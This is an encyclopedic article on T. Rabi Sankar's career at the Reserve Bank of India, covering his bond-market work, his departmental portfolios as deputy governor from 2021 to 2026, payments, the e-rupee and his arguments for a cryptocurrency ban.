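# T. Rabi Sankar: career at the Reserve Bank of India and term as Deputy Governor, 1990 to 2026

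## Who is T. Rabi Sankar, and what did he do before becoming deputy governor?

T. Rabi Sankar is an Indian central banker who joined the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) in 1990. He became an executive director in December 2019 and was one of the bank's four deputy governors from 3 May 2021 to 2 May 2026, according to the RBI's register, *Deputy Governors*. For most of that time he worked on government debt and financial markets, which covers how the Indian state borrows and how banks and other investors then trade its bonds. He took on payments and technology at most seventeen months before the government made him deputy governor.

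### The RBI and its ranks

The RBI issues the rupee, sets interest rates, regulates banks and payment systems, and looks after the country's foreign exchange reserves. It also manages the central government's debt, which many other countries assign to their finance ministry or a separate office, and runs the government's bond auctions.

In August 2020 the Reserve Bank of India (2020) listed nearly thirty departments and units at its central office in Mumbai, and about thirty offices around the country. The list gives a fair picture of the ranks an officer rises through. A manager ran the office in Srinagar, and general managers ran several of the other small ones. A chief general manager typically headed a whole department or a large regional office. Economists, statisticians and lawyers had separate titles, such as adviser and legal adviser. Eleven executive directors, and a chief financial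 officer of the same rank, were senior to all of these.

An executive director usually oversees several departments, each with its own head. In October 2025, for instance, the Reserve Bank of India (2025) put Vivek Deep, an executive director, in charge of currency management, payment systems and the Secretary's Department. Deputy governors rank one step higher, each oversee a larger group of departments, and report to the governor.

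B.P. Kanungo, whose departure in April 2021 opened the seat that Sankar filled, took the usual route to the post. He ran the Foreign Exchange Department, then became an executive director, and in April 2017 became a deputy governor, according to the Reserve Bank of India's *List of Previous Executive Directors*. A cabinet committee under the prime minister, not the RBI, chooses the deputy governors. By convention, it picks two from the RBI's staff, one from commercial banking and one economist.

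The convention is flexible. When Sankar took office, M.K. Jain was the commercial banker and Michael Patra, who ran monetary policy, was the economist. But Patra had been an RBI executive director for five years, so three of the four deputy governors had come up through the bank. By April 2025 Patra had left, and Exim Guru, in *RBI deputy governor T Rabi Sankar gets second one-year extension* (2025), counted Sankar as one of two deputy governors who had risen through the ranks.

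### His education, and a report that conflicts with it

The Reserve Bank of India (RBI) announcement of his appointment, *Shri T. Rabi Sankar appointed as RBI Deputy Governor* (2021) ("Shri" is the Hindi equivalent of "Mr"), lists one qualification, a Master of Philosophy in economics from Jawaharlal Nehru University in New Delhi. The Hindu reported the same degree when he took office, as did a later speaker biography from Point Zero Forum, a conference on finance and technology. Both probably got it from the RBI, so they add little confirmation.

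On the day he took office, Bizz Buzz reported a different education in *Rabi Sankar is new RBI Deputy Governor* (2021): a Banaras Hindu University master's degree in "science and statistics", and an Institute of Economic Growth diploma in development planning. It cited a LinkedIn post for both. It also reported, without a source, that he joined the RBI as a research officer in September 1990. The article is time-stamped shortly after two in the morning on 3 May 2021, so the reporter almost certainly wrote it before the RBI published its own profile later that day.

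These qualifications closely match those of another RBI official with a very similar name, Ravi Shankar, a statistician who became an executive director on 1 July 2026. According to the Reserve Bank of India's *RBI appoints Shri Ravi Shankar as new Executive Director* (2026), he holds a master's degree in statistics from Banaras Hindu University and a diploma in development policy and planning from the Institute of Economic Growth in Delhi. Like Sankar, he has worked on the government securities market and debt management, which would make it even easier to mistake one man's page for the other's. IDRBT's *Former Governing Council Members* misspells Sankar's name as "Rabi Shankar", even though he sat on the banking technology institute's council.

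The most likely explanation is that the reporter found Ravi Shankar's LinkedIn page, though this is an inference. In India an MPhil follows a master's degree, and the RBI has not said where Sankar took his, so a first master's from Banaras is possible. But the match covers both a degree in one subject and a diploma from a second institution in another city, which seems unlikely to be a coincidence. The RBI also tends to list several qualifications when an official has them. Its entry for Sitikantha Pattanaik, an economist who became an executive director in 2022, lists a doctorate, an MPhil and two master's degrees.

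"Research officer" and "September" deserve the same caution, since they come from the same article and may come from the same page. Only the year he joined, 1990, is reliable. An economist or a statistician could have started as a research officer, so the title does not clearly identify either man. Exim Guru wrote in April 2025 that Sankar had spent "more than 35 years" at the bank. If exact, that would put his arrival before September 1990, but the figure is more likely rounded.

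### Rules for the bond market

The official profiles don't cover his work in the 1990s. The earliest work they describe is from the early 2000s, when he was working on government securities, the bonds and bills the Indian government issues to borrow money.

That market was changing quickly. Fleming and Sareen (2015) trace much of the change to the Fiscal Responsibility and Budget Management Act of 2003, which set a target of cutting the government's overall deficit to 3% of GDP and stopped the RBI from taking a direct part in issuing government debt. Before the act, they argue, a government securities market had little room to develop. A government that can place bonds with its own central bank needs other buyers less. Once it depends on banks, insurers and funds, it needs a market where they can resell the bonds at a fair price.

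Sankar "played a key role in creating the regulatory framework" for this market, according to *Mr T Rabi Sankar*, a profile from the Sixteenth Finance Commission of India. The commission advises on how to divide tax revenue between the central government and the states, and he was a part-time member while he was deputy governor. The profile does not name any rule he wrote or give his rank at the time. Point Zero Forum's biography has almost the same wording, so both presumably come from one text from his own office or the RBI. They are good evidence of what he worked on, but weaker evidence of how much of the result was his.

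### The trading system

The Finance Commission also calls him "instrumental in setting up" the RBI's "screen based anonymous Negotiated Dealing System (NDS)", with settlement guaranteed through a central counterparty. This could refer to either of two systems the RBI has had.

Until 2002, dealers bought and sold government bonds mainly by telephone, according to the Reserve Bank of India's *Transactions in G-secs Market through NDS and NDS-OM* (2010). They then sent the RBI paper forms to transfer the bonds, along with cheques for the money, and delays were common. The RBI introduced the Negotiated Dealing System (NDS) in February 2002 to automate this process. Banks could use it to bid in government auctions and to report their trades with one another, and the system passed the trade details on for settlement. But banks still generally agreed these trades by phone, and each side knew who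 the other was.

Anonymous trading came three and a half years later, on 1 August 2005, when the RBI added NDS-OM (OM stands for order matching). The Reserve Bank of India's *NDS-OM* (2005) describes it as an "anonymous screen based order matching module on NDS". The Finance Commission's description fits NDS-OM because it mentions anonymity, though it uses the name of the older system that NDS-OM was part of. The guarantee alone would not identify the system, because the central counterparty also guaranteed telephone trades that dealers reported on the NDS. Sankar may well have worked on both systems.

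A dealer on NDS-OM enters a bid to buy or an offer to sell a particular bond, stating a price and an amount. The standard lot is 5 crore rupees (50 million). The dealer can display all or part of the amount, and can leave the order open all day, set a time for it to expire, or have it cancelled at once if nothing matches. The computer pairs bids with offers by price and, where prices are equal, by time.

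Suppose Bank A offers one lot of a bond at 100.10 rupees per 100 of face value. Bank B then offers a lot of the same bond at 100.05, and three minutes later Bank C offers one at the same price as B. Bank D bids for one lot at 100.05. A's price is too high and B offered before C, so B sells to D, and neither bank learns the other's name.

This would be risky if B then had to rely on an unknown buyer to pay. The Clearing Corporation of India Limited (CCIL), a company whose shareholders are mostly banks and financial institutions, removes that risk through a legal step called novation. This replaces the original trade with two, in which B sells to CCIL and CCIL sells to D. If D fails to pay, CCIL still owes B the money and bears the loss. Anonymity depends on this arrangement, because a bank can safely trade with an unknown counterparty only if it has no exposure to it. For the same reason,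 the RBI told banks in August 2005 that their back offices no longer had to confirm NDS-OM trades with each other, though all other government securities trades still needed physical confirmation.

The next step is settlement, in which CCIL adds up each member's trades and works out the net amount of money, and of each bond, that the member must deliver or will receive. If D in the example sells its lot later that day at 100.08, for the same settlement date, the purchase and sale cancel out, so D delivers no bonds and collects the difference of 0.03 per 100, or 15,000 rupees on the lot. At the end of the day, CCIL sends the net figures to the RBI, where the members hold their securities accounts. Bonds and money then change hands at the same time, under a rule known as delivery versus payment, so that nobody gives up one without getting the other.

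Dealers could get better prices on screen than by telephone. Someone who knows that a particular bank has to sell can quote it a worse price, and the screen hid this information. It also showed bids, offers and recent trades as they happened, whereas news of a telephone trade could take up to half an hour to spread. NDS-OM also became the only place for "when-issued" trading, in which dealers buy and sell a bond between the announcement of its auction and its issue. This trading gives the government an early indication of the price the new bond will fetch.

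By April 2010 NDS-OM had more than 130 direct members and over 80% of trading volume in government securities. It is still in use. In 2025 Informist reported, in *Matching Order Primary members own gilt acct holders to now trade gilts*, that the RBI had widened the range of trades that members could match on it. Fleming and Sareen, who used the Indian market to study changes in market structure, write that NDS-OM transformed trading and reporting in government bonds. Individuals had no access in 2010, a gap that the RBI's Retail Direct portal later addressed while Sankar was deputy governor.

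The system Sankar helped set up was a success, but it is harder to say how much he contributed to it. B. Mahapatra, a chief general manager, signed the RBI's circular of August 2005, and Sankar would not head a department for at least another decade. The description of him as "instrumental" comes from an official biography, and a project of this kind needed the RBI, CCIL and the large banks to work together.

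### The Finance Ministry, Bangladesh and the IMF

Sankar also worked for the Indian government at some point, helping to set up a public debt management unit in the Ministry of Finance. The Finance Commission does not name the unit or say when he worked there. He was presumably on loan from the RBI, which describes him as a career central banker. The work would have shown him government borrowing from the ministry's side. The RBI sells the bonds, but the ministry decides how much to borrow and pays the interest, and a debt unit gives it its own staff to think about both.

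He also advised the government of Bangladesh on its government securities market, again at a date the profiles leave out. From 2005 to 2011 he was a consultant to the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial difficulty and advises governments on their finances. He worked on developing government bond markets and managing debt. The IMF often hires serving officials for short advisory visits, so he could have done this alongside his job in Mumbai, but the RBI gives only the years. It is also unclear whether the Bangladesh work was part of the consultancy. The consultancy began the year NDS-OM opened, when experience of building a bond market would have been useful to other countries trying to do the same.

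### From market regulation to payments

In August 2016, R. Subramanian headed the RBI's Financial Markets Regulation Department, and Sankar did not yet head any department or office, according to the bank's annual staff list (Reserve Bank of India, 2016). By August 2017, Sankar had replaced Subramanian, with the rank of chief general manager (Reserve Bank of India, 2017). He still held the post in August 2018 (Reserve Bank of India, 2018) and August 2019 (Reserve Bank of India, *Principal Officers*, 2019).

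This department writes the rules for the bond, currency and money markets under the RBI's authority. It is separate from the Department of Regulation, which writes the rules for banks and other lenders. The post was a natural one for Sankar, who had worked on the framework of the government bond market about fifteen years earlier, and he held it for at least two years.

Sankar became an executive director on 2 December 2019, according to the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), and held that rank until 2 May 2021, the day before he became deputy governor. He oversaw payment systems, information technology, fintech and the Risk Monitoring Department, which tracks risks to the RBI itself. Fintech had no department of its own until January 2022. The RBI listed these duties in its May 2021 announcement, and he may not have held all of them from the start.

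It was a considerable change of subject, but the two fields overlap. Much of the difficulty in a bond trading system is in settlement, which means making sure that money and securities reach the right accounts at the same time, and payment systems involve a closely related problem. The portfolio also put him in line for the next job. Bizz Buzz reported that Kanungo's departments included fintech, information technology, payments and risk monitoring, so Sankar had probably been reporting to the man he replaced.

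As part of his technology work, Sankar chaired Indian Financial Technology and Allied Services (IFTAS), which runs shared networks and messaging for Indian banks. One of these is the Indian Financial Network, a closed network that institutions must join before trading on NDS-OM. He was also a director of Reserve Bank Information Technology Private Limited (ReBIT), a subsidiary that handles technology projects and cyber security for the RBI, and sat on the governing council of the Institute for Development and Research in Banking Technology (IDRBT), the RBI's research and training institute in Hyderabad. He had also represented the RBI at the Bank for International Settlements, the organisation in Basel through which central banks cooperate.

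Only his seat on the IDRBT council has firm dates. He joined on 2 June 2020, the same day as Deepak Kumar, the head of the RBI's information technology department, and left on 13 May 2021, ten days after becoming deputy governor. Years later, PSU Watch's *Govt extends tenure of RBI Deputy Governor T Rabi Sankar by one year* still described him as a member, probably because the reporter relied on the RBI's 2021 announcement.

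## How long was he deputy governor, and which departments did he oversee?

Sankar was deputy governor for five years, from 3 May 2021 to 2 May 2026. The government gave him a three-year term and extended it twice, by a year each time. For all five years he oversaw payments, information technology, banknotes, foreign exchange rules, the investment of the country's reserves and the sale of government debt. He also oversaw the Fintech Department from June 2023 at the latest, and financial market regulation from January 2025. Other deputy governors oversaw bank regulation and supervision.

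### Appointment and extensions

B.P. Kanungo's three-year term was due to end in April 2020, and the government extended it by one year. Business Today (2021) mentions reports that the RBI had cancelled the 10 March 2021 interviews for his post, which led to speculation that he would get a second extension. He retired on 2 April without one.

The post then stayed empty for a month. The Appointments Committee of the Cabinet approved Sankar's appointment on Saturday 1 May, according to Free Press Journal's *Govt appoints Rabi Sankar as next RBI deputy governor* (2021). The government issued the notification on Monday 3 May, and he took office the same day.

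The newspaper said his term was three years or until he reached retirement age, whichever came first. The Reserve Bank of India said it was three years "or until further orders", which let the government end the appointment early. The bank used the same phrase for his colleagues, so the wording was standard and did not reflect on him.

His official biography, the Reserve Bank of India's *Shri T. Rabi Sankar*, records two extensions of his term, from 3 May 2024 and from 3 May 2025. The RBI announced the first on 24 April 2024, according to *People*, a Central Banking report on appointments. The RBI's one-sentence release on the second, *Shri T. Rabi Sankar re-appointed as RBI Deputy Governor* (2025), gives no reason for it.

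The extensions are probably weak evidence of how the government rated him, because five years had become the usual total. Michael Patra and M. Rajeshwar Rao, who were deputy governors when he arrived, also served three years and then two one-year extensions. M.K. Jain served three years and then two more.

### When he left

Sankar gave up the post on 2 May 2026, on completing his tenure, according to the Reserve Bank of India's *Governance, Human Resources and Organisational Management* (2026), a chapter of the annual report it published at the end of that month. The news agency IANS reported on 2 May that he had "retired late last month", which would be April, but the RBI chapter is the better source. It is the bank's formal record, its date matches the RBI's register of deputy governors, and a one-year extension from 3 May 2025 would run out on 2 May. IANS's *Rohit Jain named RBI deputy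 governor for three-year term* is mainly about his successor and mentions the retirement in passing.

The difference may be because 1 May is a public holiday in Mumbai and 2 May 2026 was a Saturday, so his last ordinary working day may well have been Thursday 30 April. Rohit Jain's appointment was to start on Sunday 3 May, and he took charge on Monday 4 May.

"Retired" is also a slightly imprecise description of Sankar's departure in 2026. Jain and Shirish Chandra Murmu, the two most recent deputy governors from the RBI's staff, each took voluntary retirement from the bank's service to accept the post. Sankar presumably did the same in 2021, in which case his staff career ended then and only his government appointment expired in 2026. He does not appear to have taken a new public post since.

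### His departments, 2021 to 2026

All the deputy governors sit on the Central Board, which governs the RBI, but each oversees a separate group of departments. The RBI publishes a new allocation of departments when a deputy governor joins or leaves. Each change to Sankar's list in the table below coincided with a colleague's arrival or departure, so the changes do not reliably indicate his standing.

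| Department | May 2021 | June 2023 | Jan 2025 | May 2025 | Oct 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment and Settlement Systems | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Information Technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Currency Management | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Foreign Exchange | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| External Investments and Operations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internal Debt Management | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
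| Government and Bank Accounts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Right to Information Division | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Fintech | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human Resource Management | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Central Security Cell | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Financial Markets Regulation | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Financial Markets Operations | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| Corporate Strategy and Budget | – | – | – | – | Yes |
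| Risk Monitoring | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| Secretary's Department | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| Rajbhasha (official language) | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| **Total** | **8** | **11** | **13** | **12** | **12** |

The Reserve Bank of India (RBI) gave him eight departments on his first day as deputy governor (Reserve Bank of India, 2021), and he kept six of them until the end of his term. Payment and Settlement Systems oversees the systems that move money between accounts, including the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), India's system for instant transfers by phone. Currency Management manages the supply of banknotes and coins. The Foreign Exchange Department writes rules for moving money into and out of India, while External Investments and Operations invests the foreign reserves. Information Technology runs the RBI's own systems.

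Internal Debt Management, which handles the government's borrowing, was the closest of the six departments to his earlier career. The Sixteenth Finance Commission of India's profile of him credits him with a key role in launching the Retail Direct portal. It also lists his responsibilities at the RBI, which match the six departments one for one.

Kanungo had overseen at least three of the six departments: payments, currency and external investments. Sankar kept payments and information technology, which he had handled as an executive director, under their own names. Risk monitoring went to Rao, and Sankar did not get it back until October 2025.

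Sankar's portfolio first grew when M.K. Jain left and the Reserve Bank of India (2023) split Jain's departments among the three remaining deputy governors from 22 June 2023, bringing Sankar's total to thirteen. Four days later, the new deputy governor, Swaminathan Janakiraman, took over the Premises Department and Rajbhasha, which promotes the use of Hindi in the bank's work. This left Sankar with the eleven departments listed in the Reserve Bank of India's *Portfolios of Deputy Governors* (2023). He kept two of Jain's former departments, Human Resource Management and the Central Security Cell, for more than two years.

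The totals are a poor measure of his workload. For example, the RBI received 31,995 requests and 2,567 appeals under the Right to Information Act in the year to March 2026, though the Right to Information Division sounds minor beside payments. Human Resource Management covered a staff of 13,520 at the end of 2024.

Patra's term ended on 14 January 2025 with no successor in place, so the RBI divided all 33 departments among three people, as Outlook Business' *RBI Rejigs portfolios of Deputy Governors as MD Patra's Term Ends* (2025) reported. Rao, the longest-serving, took monetary policy. Sankar received the most departments, thirteen, including two that had been Patra's, according to the Reserve Bank of India's January notice, *Portfolios of Deputy Governors* (2025). The two were Financial Markets Regulation, which Sankar had headed as a chief general manager, and Financial Markets Operations,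 which carries out the RBI's own market transactions.

This put an unusual amount of market business under one deputy governor. Sankar now oversaw the rules for the bond and currency markets, the RBI's trading in them, the government's bond sales and the investment of the reserves. The arrangement lasted three and a half months, until Poonam Gupta, an economist, became a deputy governor on 2 May 2025. The Reserve Bank of India's *Portfolios of Deputy Governors* (2025), dated the same day, assigned her market operations and monetary policy.

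The last change came on 9 October 2025, the day after Rao left. Sankar gave up four departments and gained four, according to the Reserve Bank of India's *Portfolios of Deputy Governors* (2025) for that day. Of the four he gave up, Government and Bank Accounts, which handles the RBI's work as banker to the government and other banks, went to Murmu, and the other three went to Swaminathan.

The four departments he gained deal mostly with running the RBI itself. Corporate Strategy and Budget prepares the bank's annual budget, its medium-term strategy and its plans for keeping critical operations going in a crisis. Risk Monitoring's new incident-reporting system went live on 1 April 2026, a month before he left. The RBI completed a new strategy, Utkarsh 2029, in the year to March 2026, but Gupta had overseen the strategy department for much of that year, so the document should not be treated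 as Sankar's.

The same notice made him responsible for "co-ordination" as the most senior deputy governor. Earlier notices had listed co-ordination as a numbered item, and counting it that way would bring his last total to thirteen. The duty had passed each time to the longest-serving deputy governor, first Jain, then Patra, then Rao, so receiving it was not a promotion.

### When did he have fintech?

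There is firm evidence that he oversaw this work from 22 June 2023 until he left. He also oversaw it for his first eight months, but his May 2021 list of departments does not mention it because it was then part of the payments department.

The RBI set up a small unit in its Department of Regulation in 2018 as a single point of contact for fintech. It later moved the unit to the payments department and formed a fintech division there, according to The Week's *RBI creates fintech department to promote innovation*. On 4 January 2022 it made the division a separate department. The RBI's *Regulation, Supervision and Financial Stability* (2022) states that the new department was to focus only on fintech, promoting innovation and identifying the opportunities and problems that came with it.

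The Fintech Department dealt with new financial technology that might affect the wider system and did research to support the RBI's policy. It also became responsible for coordinating fintech work within the bank and with other regulators. Inc42's *P Vasudevan Takes Over The Reins Of RBI’s Fintech Department*, a report on a 2023 change of executive director, noted that companies could take policy requests to the department.

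It is unclear which deputy governor oversaw the fintech department in its first seventeen months. The executive director in charge was Ajay Kumar Choudhary. The Reserve Bank of India's *RBI appoints Shri Ajay Kumar Choudhary as new Executive Director* (2022) lists his departments as fintech, risk monitoring and inspection. Rao oversaw the last two in May 2021 and on 22 June 2023. If Choudhary reported to only one deputy governor, it was probably Rao, which would mean that Sankar stopped overseeing fintech for a time.

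The Reserve Bank of India's *List of Executives*, as it stood in late November 2026, gives some support to that reading, because no executive director on it has departments that belong to different deputy governors. But the RBI has not always followed this pattern. When Rao was an executive director, he oversaw market operations, international relations, internal debt and the Secretary's Department, and by May 2021 those four were spread across three deputy governors. Sankar could therefore have kept fintech when it split from payments, which would have been the simplest arrangement.

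The gap matters less for his later record, because he oversaw the department in August 2025, when an RBI committee published FREE-AI, its report on artificial intelligence in finance.

### Did he regulate banks?

Sankar did not oversee the Department of Regulation, which writes most of the rules for banks. The department regulates commercial and co-operative banks, other lenders and credit information companies. Its rules cover, for example, how much capital a bank must hold, who may sit on its board and how it must classify bad loans. Rao oversaw the department when Sankar arrived and kept it until October 2025, when it passed to Murmu.

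Sankar did not oversee bank supervision either. M.K. Jain oversaw the Department of Supervision, which examines banks and other lenders, until June 2023. Rao oversaw it for the next four days, and Swaminathan from then on. The Enforcement Department, like the Department of Regulation, passed from Rao to Murmu.

Sankar oversaw the Financial Markets Regulation Department from 15 January 2025. The similar department names can make his responsibilities seem broader than they were. Banks are among the main traders in the markets the department regulates, so they had to follow its rules, as well as the payment and foreign exchange rules he had overseen since 2021. He therefore had power over part of what banks did.

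An RBI working group reported on lending through phone apps in November 2021 and recommended, among other things, that only regulated lenders should make such loans from their own balance sheets. The RBI's annual report lists this lending under the Department of Regulation, though most people would call it fintech. A company that offered both payments and loans on one app could therefore face rules from departments under two different deputy governors.

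### The banknote press and the Finance Commission

Sankar held at least two other positions because of, or alongside, his RBI post. The Finance Commission describes him as chairman of the RBI's banknote printing press, presumably its subsidiary Bharatiya Reserve Bank Note Mudran. The role fitted his oversight of the currency management department, which is the press's main customer.

His background in public debt was relevant to his part-time seat on the commission because the states borrow heavily and the RBI also manages their debt. The commission's profile gives no starting date for either position.

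### Who took over

Rohit Jain succeeded Sankar on 4 May 2026 for a three-year term. Jain had also spent his career at the RBI, which he joined in 1991, but in a different area. According to the Reserve Bank of India's *Shri Rohit Jain takes over as RBI Deputy Governor* (2026), he had been the executive director for supervisory assessment, and before that a chief general manager in the Department of Supervision.

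Jain did not inherit the whole portfolio. The Reserve Bank of India's *Portfolios of Deputy Governors* (2026) gave him nine of Sankar's twelve departments:

- Corporate Strategy and Budget
- External Investments and Operations
- Information Technology
- Fintech
- Financial Markets Regulation
- Foreign Exchange
- Internal Debt Management
- Rajbhasha
- Risk Monitoring

He also received Government and Bank Accounts, which had moved from Sankar to Murmu seven months earlier. Murmu took payments and currency management. Swaminathan took the Secretary's Department and, as the new senior deputy governor, co-ordination.

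Moving payments to Murmu is the most significant of these changes. It put the rules for payment systems and banks under the same deputy governor, and it separated payments from fintech. Sankar had overseen payments and fintech together for nearly three years. The RBI's list of executives showed the same division of responsibilities in late November 2026.

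## What did he do and argue on payments and digital money?

Sankar oversaw India's payment systems through five years of rapid growth. In three speeches, he argued that the RBI had good reason to issue digital money, and that India should ban cryptocurrencies and did not need stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies designed to hold a steady value. The RBI issued a digital rupee, but it makes up a tiny share of India's currency. The government taxed cryptocurrencies instead of banning them.

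### UPI: the regulator and the operator

The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), not the RBI, runs UPI, the network through which banks and payment apps send each other instructions. The RBI decides which companies may operate payment systems, sets rules on matters such as how customers confirm a payment, and inspects the operators. In the year to March 2026 it inspected 90 of them, including NPCI, according to the RBI's *Payment and Settlement Systems and Information Technology* (2026).

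Sankar shared the regulator's powers with others. A committee of the RBI's Central Board regulated payment systems until May 2025, when the Payments Regulatory Board replaced it. Governor Sanjay Malhotra chaired the new board's first meeting in January 2026. Sankar attended as a member, along with an RBI executive director, two senior government officials and a retired civil servant.

The number of UPI payments rose by 84% between 2023-24 and 2025-26, the last full financial year of his term:

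| Year to March | Payments (billion) | Value (trillion rupees) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 131.1 | 200.0 |
| 2025 | 185.9 | 260.6 |
| 2026 | 241.6 | 314.2 |

The average payment fell from about 1,525 rupees to 1,300, which suggests that people were using UPI for more small purchases. By 2025-26, UPI accounted for nearly 86% of retail payments by number but only 30% by value. In May 2026, the month Sankar left, it handled 23.6 billion payments, according to NPCI figures in Business Today's *Did you know India's cash demand is strong* (2026).

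This growth is weak evidence of Sankar's influence, because it started long before he took office. In July 2021 he said that digital payments in India had grown by 55% a year over the previous five years.

### Payments across borders

Since February 2023, a link between UPI and PayNow, Singapore's equivalent, has let people send money between India and Singapore in real time. Some merchants in eight countries, including France, Nepal and the United Arab Emirates, accept UPI payments by QR code. An NPCI subsidiary arranges much of the expansion with partners abroad.

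Linking national payment systems in pairs becomes unwieldy as more countries join, because ten countries would need 45 links for each to reach all the others. Project Nexus, which began at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), is meant to solve this by connecting each system once to a shared hub, so ten countries would need ten connections. The Reserve Bank of India still described the project as ongoing in May 2026.

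### Selling government bonds to individuals

Retail Direct is an RBI portal where individuals can buy government bonds directly. An investor opens an account with the RBI and links it to her bank account, where she receives the interest and final repayment. She can bid for new bonds at government auctions or buy existing ones from other investors. The RBI charges nothing to open or keep the account, according to a JPMorgan guide for investors.

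In Sankar's last full year, the Reserve Bank of India added automatic bidding for treasury bills, which are short-term government debt, according to its *Public Debt Management* (2026). The bank also made it easier to move bonds between Retail Direct and the accounts in which Indians usually hold shares.

The portal had 361,402 accounts on 27 April 2026, up 54% in a year, Outlook Money reported. Traded volume reached 82.1 billion rupees by mid-March 2026, up from 17.6 billion a year earlier, according to Millennium Post's *Retail participation in G-Secs picks up*. But the portal remains a minor channel even for products aimed at households. In 2025-26 it brought in less than 9% of the money the government raised from its floating-rate savings bonds.

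Sankar's part in the launch is unclear. Governor Shaktikanta Das announced the scheme, according to Business Standard's *Retail Direct*. The Finance Commission's profile credits Sankar with a key role but does not specify what he contributed.

### The RBI Innovation Hub

The Reserve Bank Innovation Hub is an RBI subsidiary that builds technology for many financial firms to share. Its Unified Lending Interface gives a lender one connection to many sources of information about a borrower, such as land records. By March 2026 the interface had 117 lenders and 134 data services, according to the RBI. The hub also developed the fraud detection tool MuleHunter.ai. It is building a shared registry of suspicious payments, which seven banks had joined on a trial basis.

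The Fintech Department, which Sankar oversaw, reports on the hub's work, but the RBI attributes the projects to the hub, not to him.

### His case for a digital rupee

Less than three months after becoming Deputy Governor, Sankar gave a speech, *Central Bank Digital Currency* (2021), explaining why a central bank might issue digital money. He presented these as his personal views.

Sankar argued that money either has value in itself, like gold, or is a debt that somebody owes. A banknote is a debt of the central bank, so a central bank digital currency (CBDC) is the same money in another form, and people should be able to exchange it for cash one for one. Bank deposits are debts of private companies, but the state licenses those companies and depositors can turn their balances into cash at par. Nobody owes the holder of a bitcoin anything, so in his view it is not money.

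This shows that the RBI could issue a digital rupee, but leaves open whether it should. Sankar acknowledged that the need was less obvious in India, which already had cheap, instant digital payments. His first argument for a CBDC was that it removes a step from payments.

Suppose a customer pays a shopkeeper 200 rupees over UPI. Her bank takes 200 rupees off her balance, and his bank adds 200 to his. Her bank then owes his bank 200 rupees until they settle. With a digital rupee, she transfers 200 rupees of RBI money from her digital wallet to his, much like handing him banknotes. The banks owe each other nothing, so neither is at risk if the other fails before it pays.

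His second reason was the cost of printing, moving and storing cash. An RBI survey of six cities in 2018-19 had found that people still preferred cash, especially for payments up to 500 rupees. Sankar accepted that a CBDC would not attract people who disliked digital payments in general. But he thought those who valued the privacy of cash might switch, as long as the CBDC was anonymous too.

The third was defensive. If private digital currencies caught on, they could displace currencies such as the rupee that are not freely convertible. An official digital currency might keep people using rupees.

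He also discussed the main danger of a CBDC, that people would move money out of bank deposits and leave banks with less to lend. In a panic, they could do so much faster than by queuing for cash. He expected the effect to be limited because a CBDC would pay no interest.

An editorial in The Hindu welcomed the clarity of the speech. Four years later, R. Gurumurthy, a former central banker, was more critical. In *Stablecoins, CBDCs, and the RBI's Selective Logic* (2025), he asked what unique purpose the digital rupee served. The results so far make that question hard to answer.

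### The e-rupee in practice

The retail version of the e-rupee is for the public, who hold it in digital wallets. Its pilot began in December 2022 and had six million users and 17 participating banks by March 2025, according to Outlook Money's *CBDC-Retail Pilot Expands Rapidly*. The wholesale version is for financial institutions, which have used it to settle government bond trades and loans to one another. In 2025-26 the RBI extended it to certificates of deposit, a form of short-term bank borrowing, issued as digital tokens.

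The Reserve Bank of India reported 7.7 billion e-rupees in circulation on 31 March 2026, down 24% from a year earlier. The value of banknotes rose by 11.9% over the same year to 41.2 trillion rupees, more than 5,000 times as much. The e-rupee figure measures how much people held on one day, not how much they spent, so payments may not have fallen as much. Even so, there is no sign that the e-rupee is replacing cash.

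Privacy may be part of the explanation. In December 2025 Sankar was still recommending anonymity for small payments to encourage use, more than four years after he said it was needed to win over cash users.

The RBI has since put more weight on the e-rupee's programmability, which he did not mention in 2021. This feature lets the sender restrict how the recipient uses the money. A government could, for example, pay farmers a subsidy that they can spend only at fertiliser shops. India was running at least ten trials of welfare payments by April 2026, according to a Reuters report cited by Deccan Chronicle. Geeta Chugh, an analyst at S&P Global, expects UPI to remain the main payment system but sees a role for the e-rupee in subsidies and targeted lending, according to Business Today's *Will MDR on UPI give a boost to digital rupee?* (2026).

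Sankar argued publicly for the e-rupee early on, but a government committee set up in 2017 had already recommended a central bank digital currency, and the government announced the launch in its 2022-23 budget. It is unclear whether he oversaw the Fintech Department when the retail pilot began, but he did when the e-rupee reached six million users and when its circulation fell.

### His case for banning cryptocurrencies

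In February 2022, days after the government set out how it would tax cryptocurrencies, Sankar (2022) called a ban "perhaps the most advisable choice open to India" in *Cryptocurrencies*.

He argued that a cryptocurrency such as bitcoin has no issuer, produces no income and has no practical use, so it is not a currency, a financial asset or a commodity. He compared it to a bond that pays no interest and never returns the buyer's money, which would be worth nothing. He also likened cryptocurrencies to Ponzi schemes and suggested they might be worse.

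Sankar's case for banning cryptocurrencies depended less on their being bad investments, which are usually legal, than on what would happen if they succeeded. He argued that Indians might move savings from rupee deposits into private currencies priced in dollars. Banks would then have less to lend, and the RBI's interest rates would affect less of the economy. Money could also leave the country outside India's exchange controls, and anonymous payments would help criminals.

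Crypto exchanges and investors wanted the government to regulate cryptocurrencies as an asset, according to a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post. Sankar went through the arguments for regulation:

| Argument against a ban | Sankar's reply |
|---|---|
| It would hold back blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies. | A blockchain can work without its own currency. |
| Most major countries prefer regulation. | Rich countries have convertible currencies, faster courts and more power over crypto companies. |
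| Indian investors would lose money. | The RBI had warned them for years, most held little, and the government could give them time to sell. |
| People would ignore it. | Most investors obey the law, and drug trafficking also persists despite a ban. |
| India could allow cryptocurrencies as investments but not as money. | People would still use them for savings in place of rupees. |

Sankar's reply about blockchain is convincing, but his reply about enforcement is less so. He said that regulators could not regulate something they could not define, and would often find nobody to hold responsible. A ban has the same problems, because lawmakers must define what they are prohibiting and police would have to trace the same anonymous payments.

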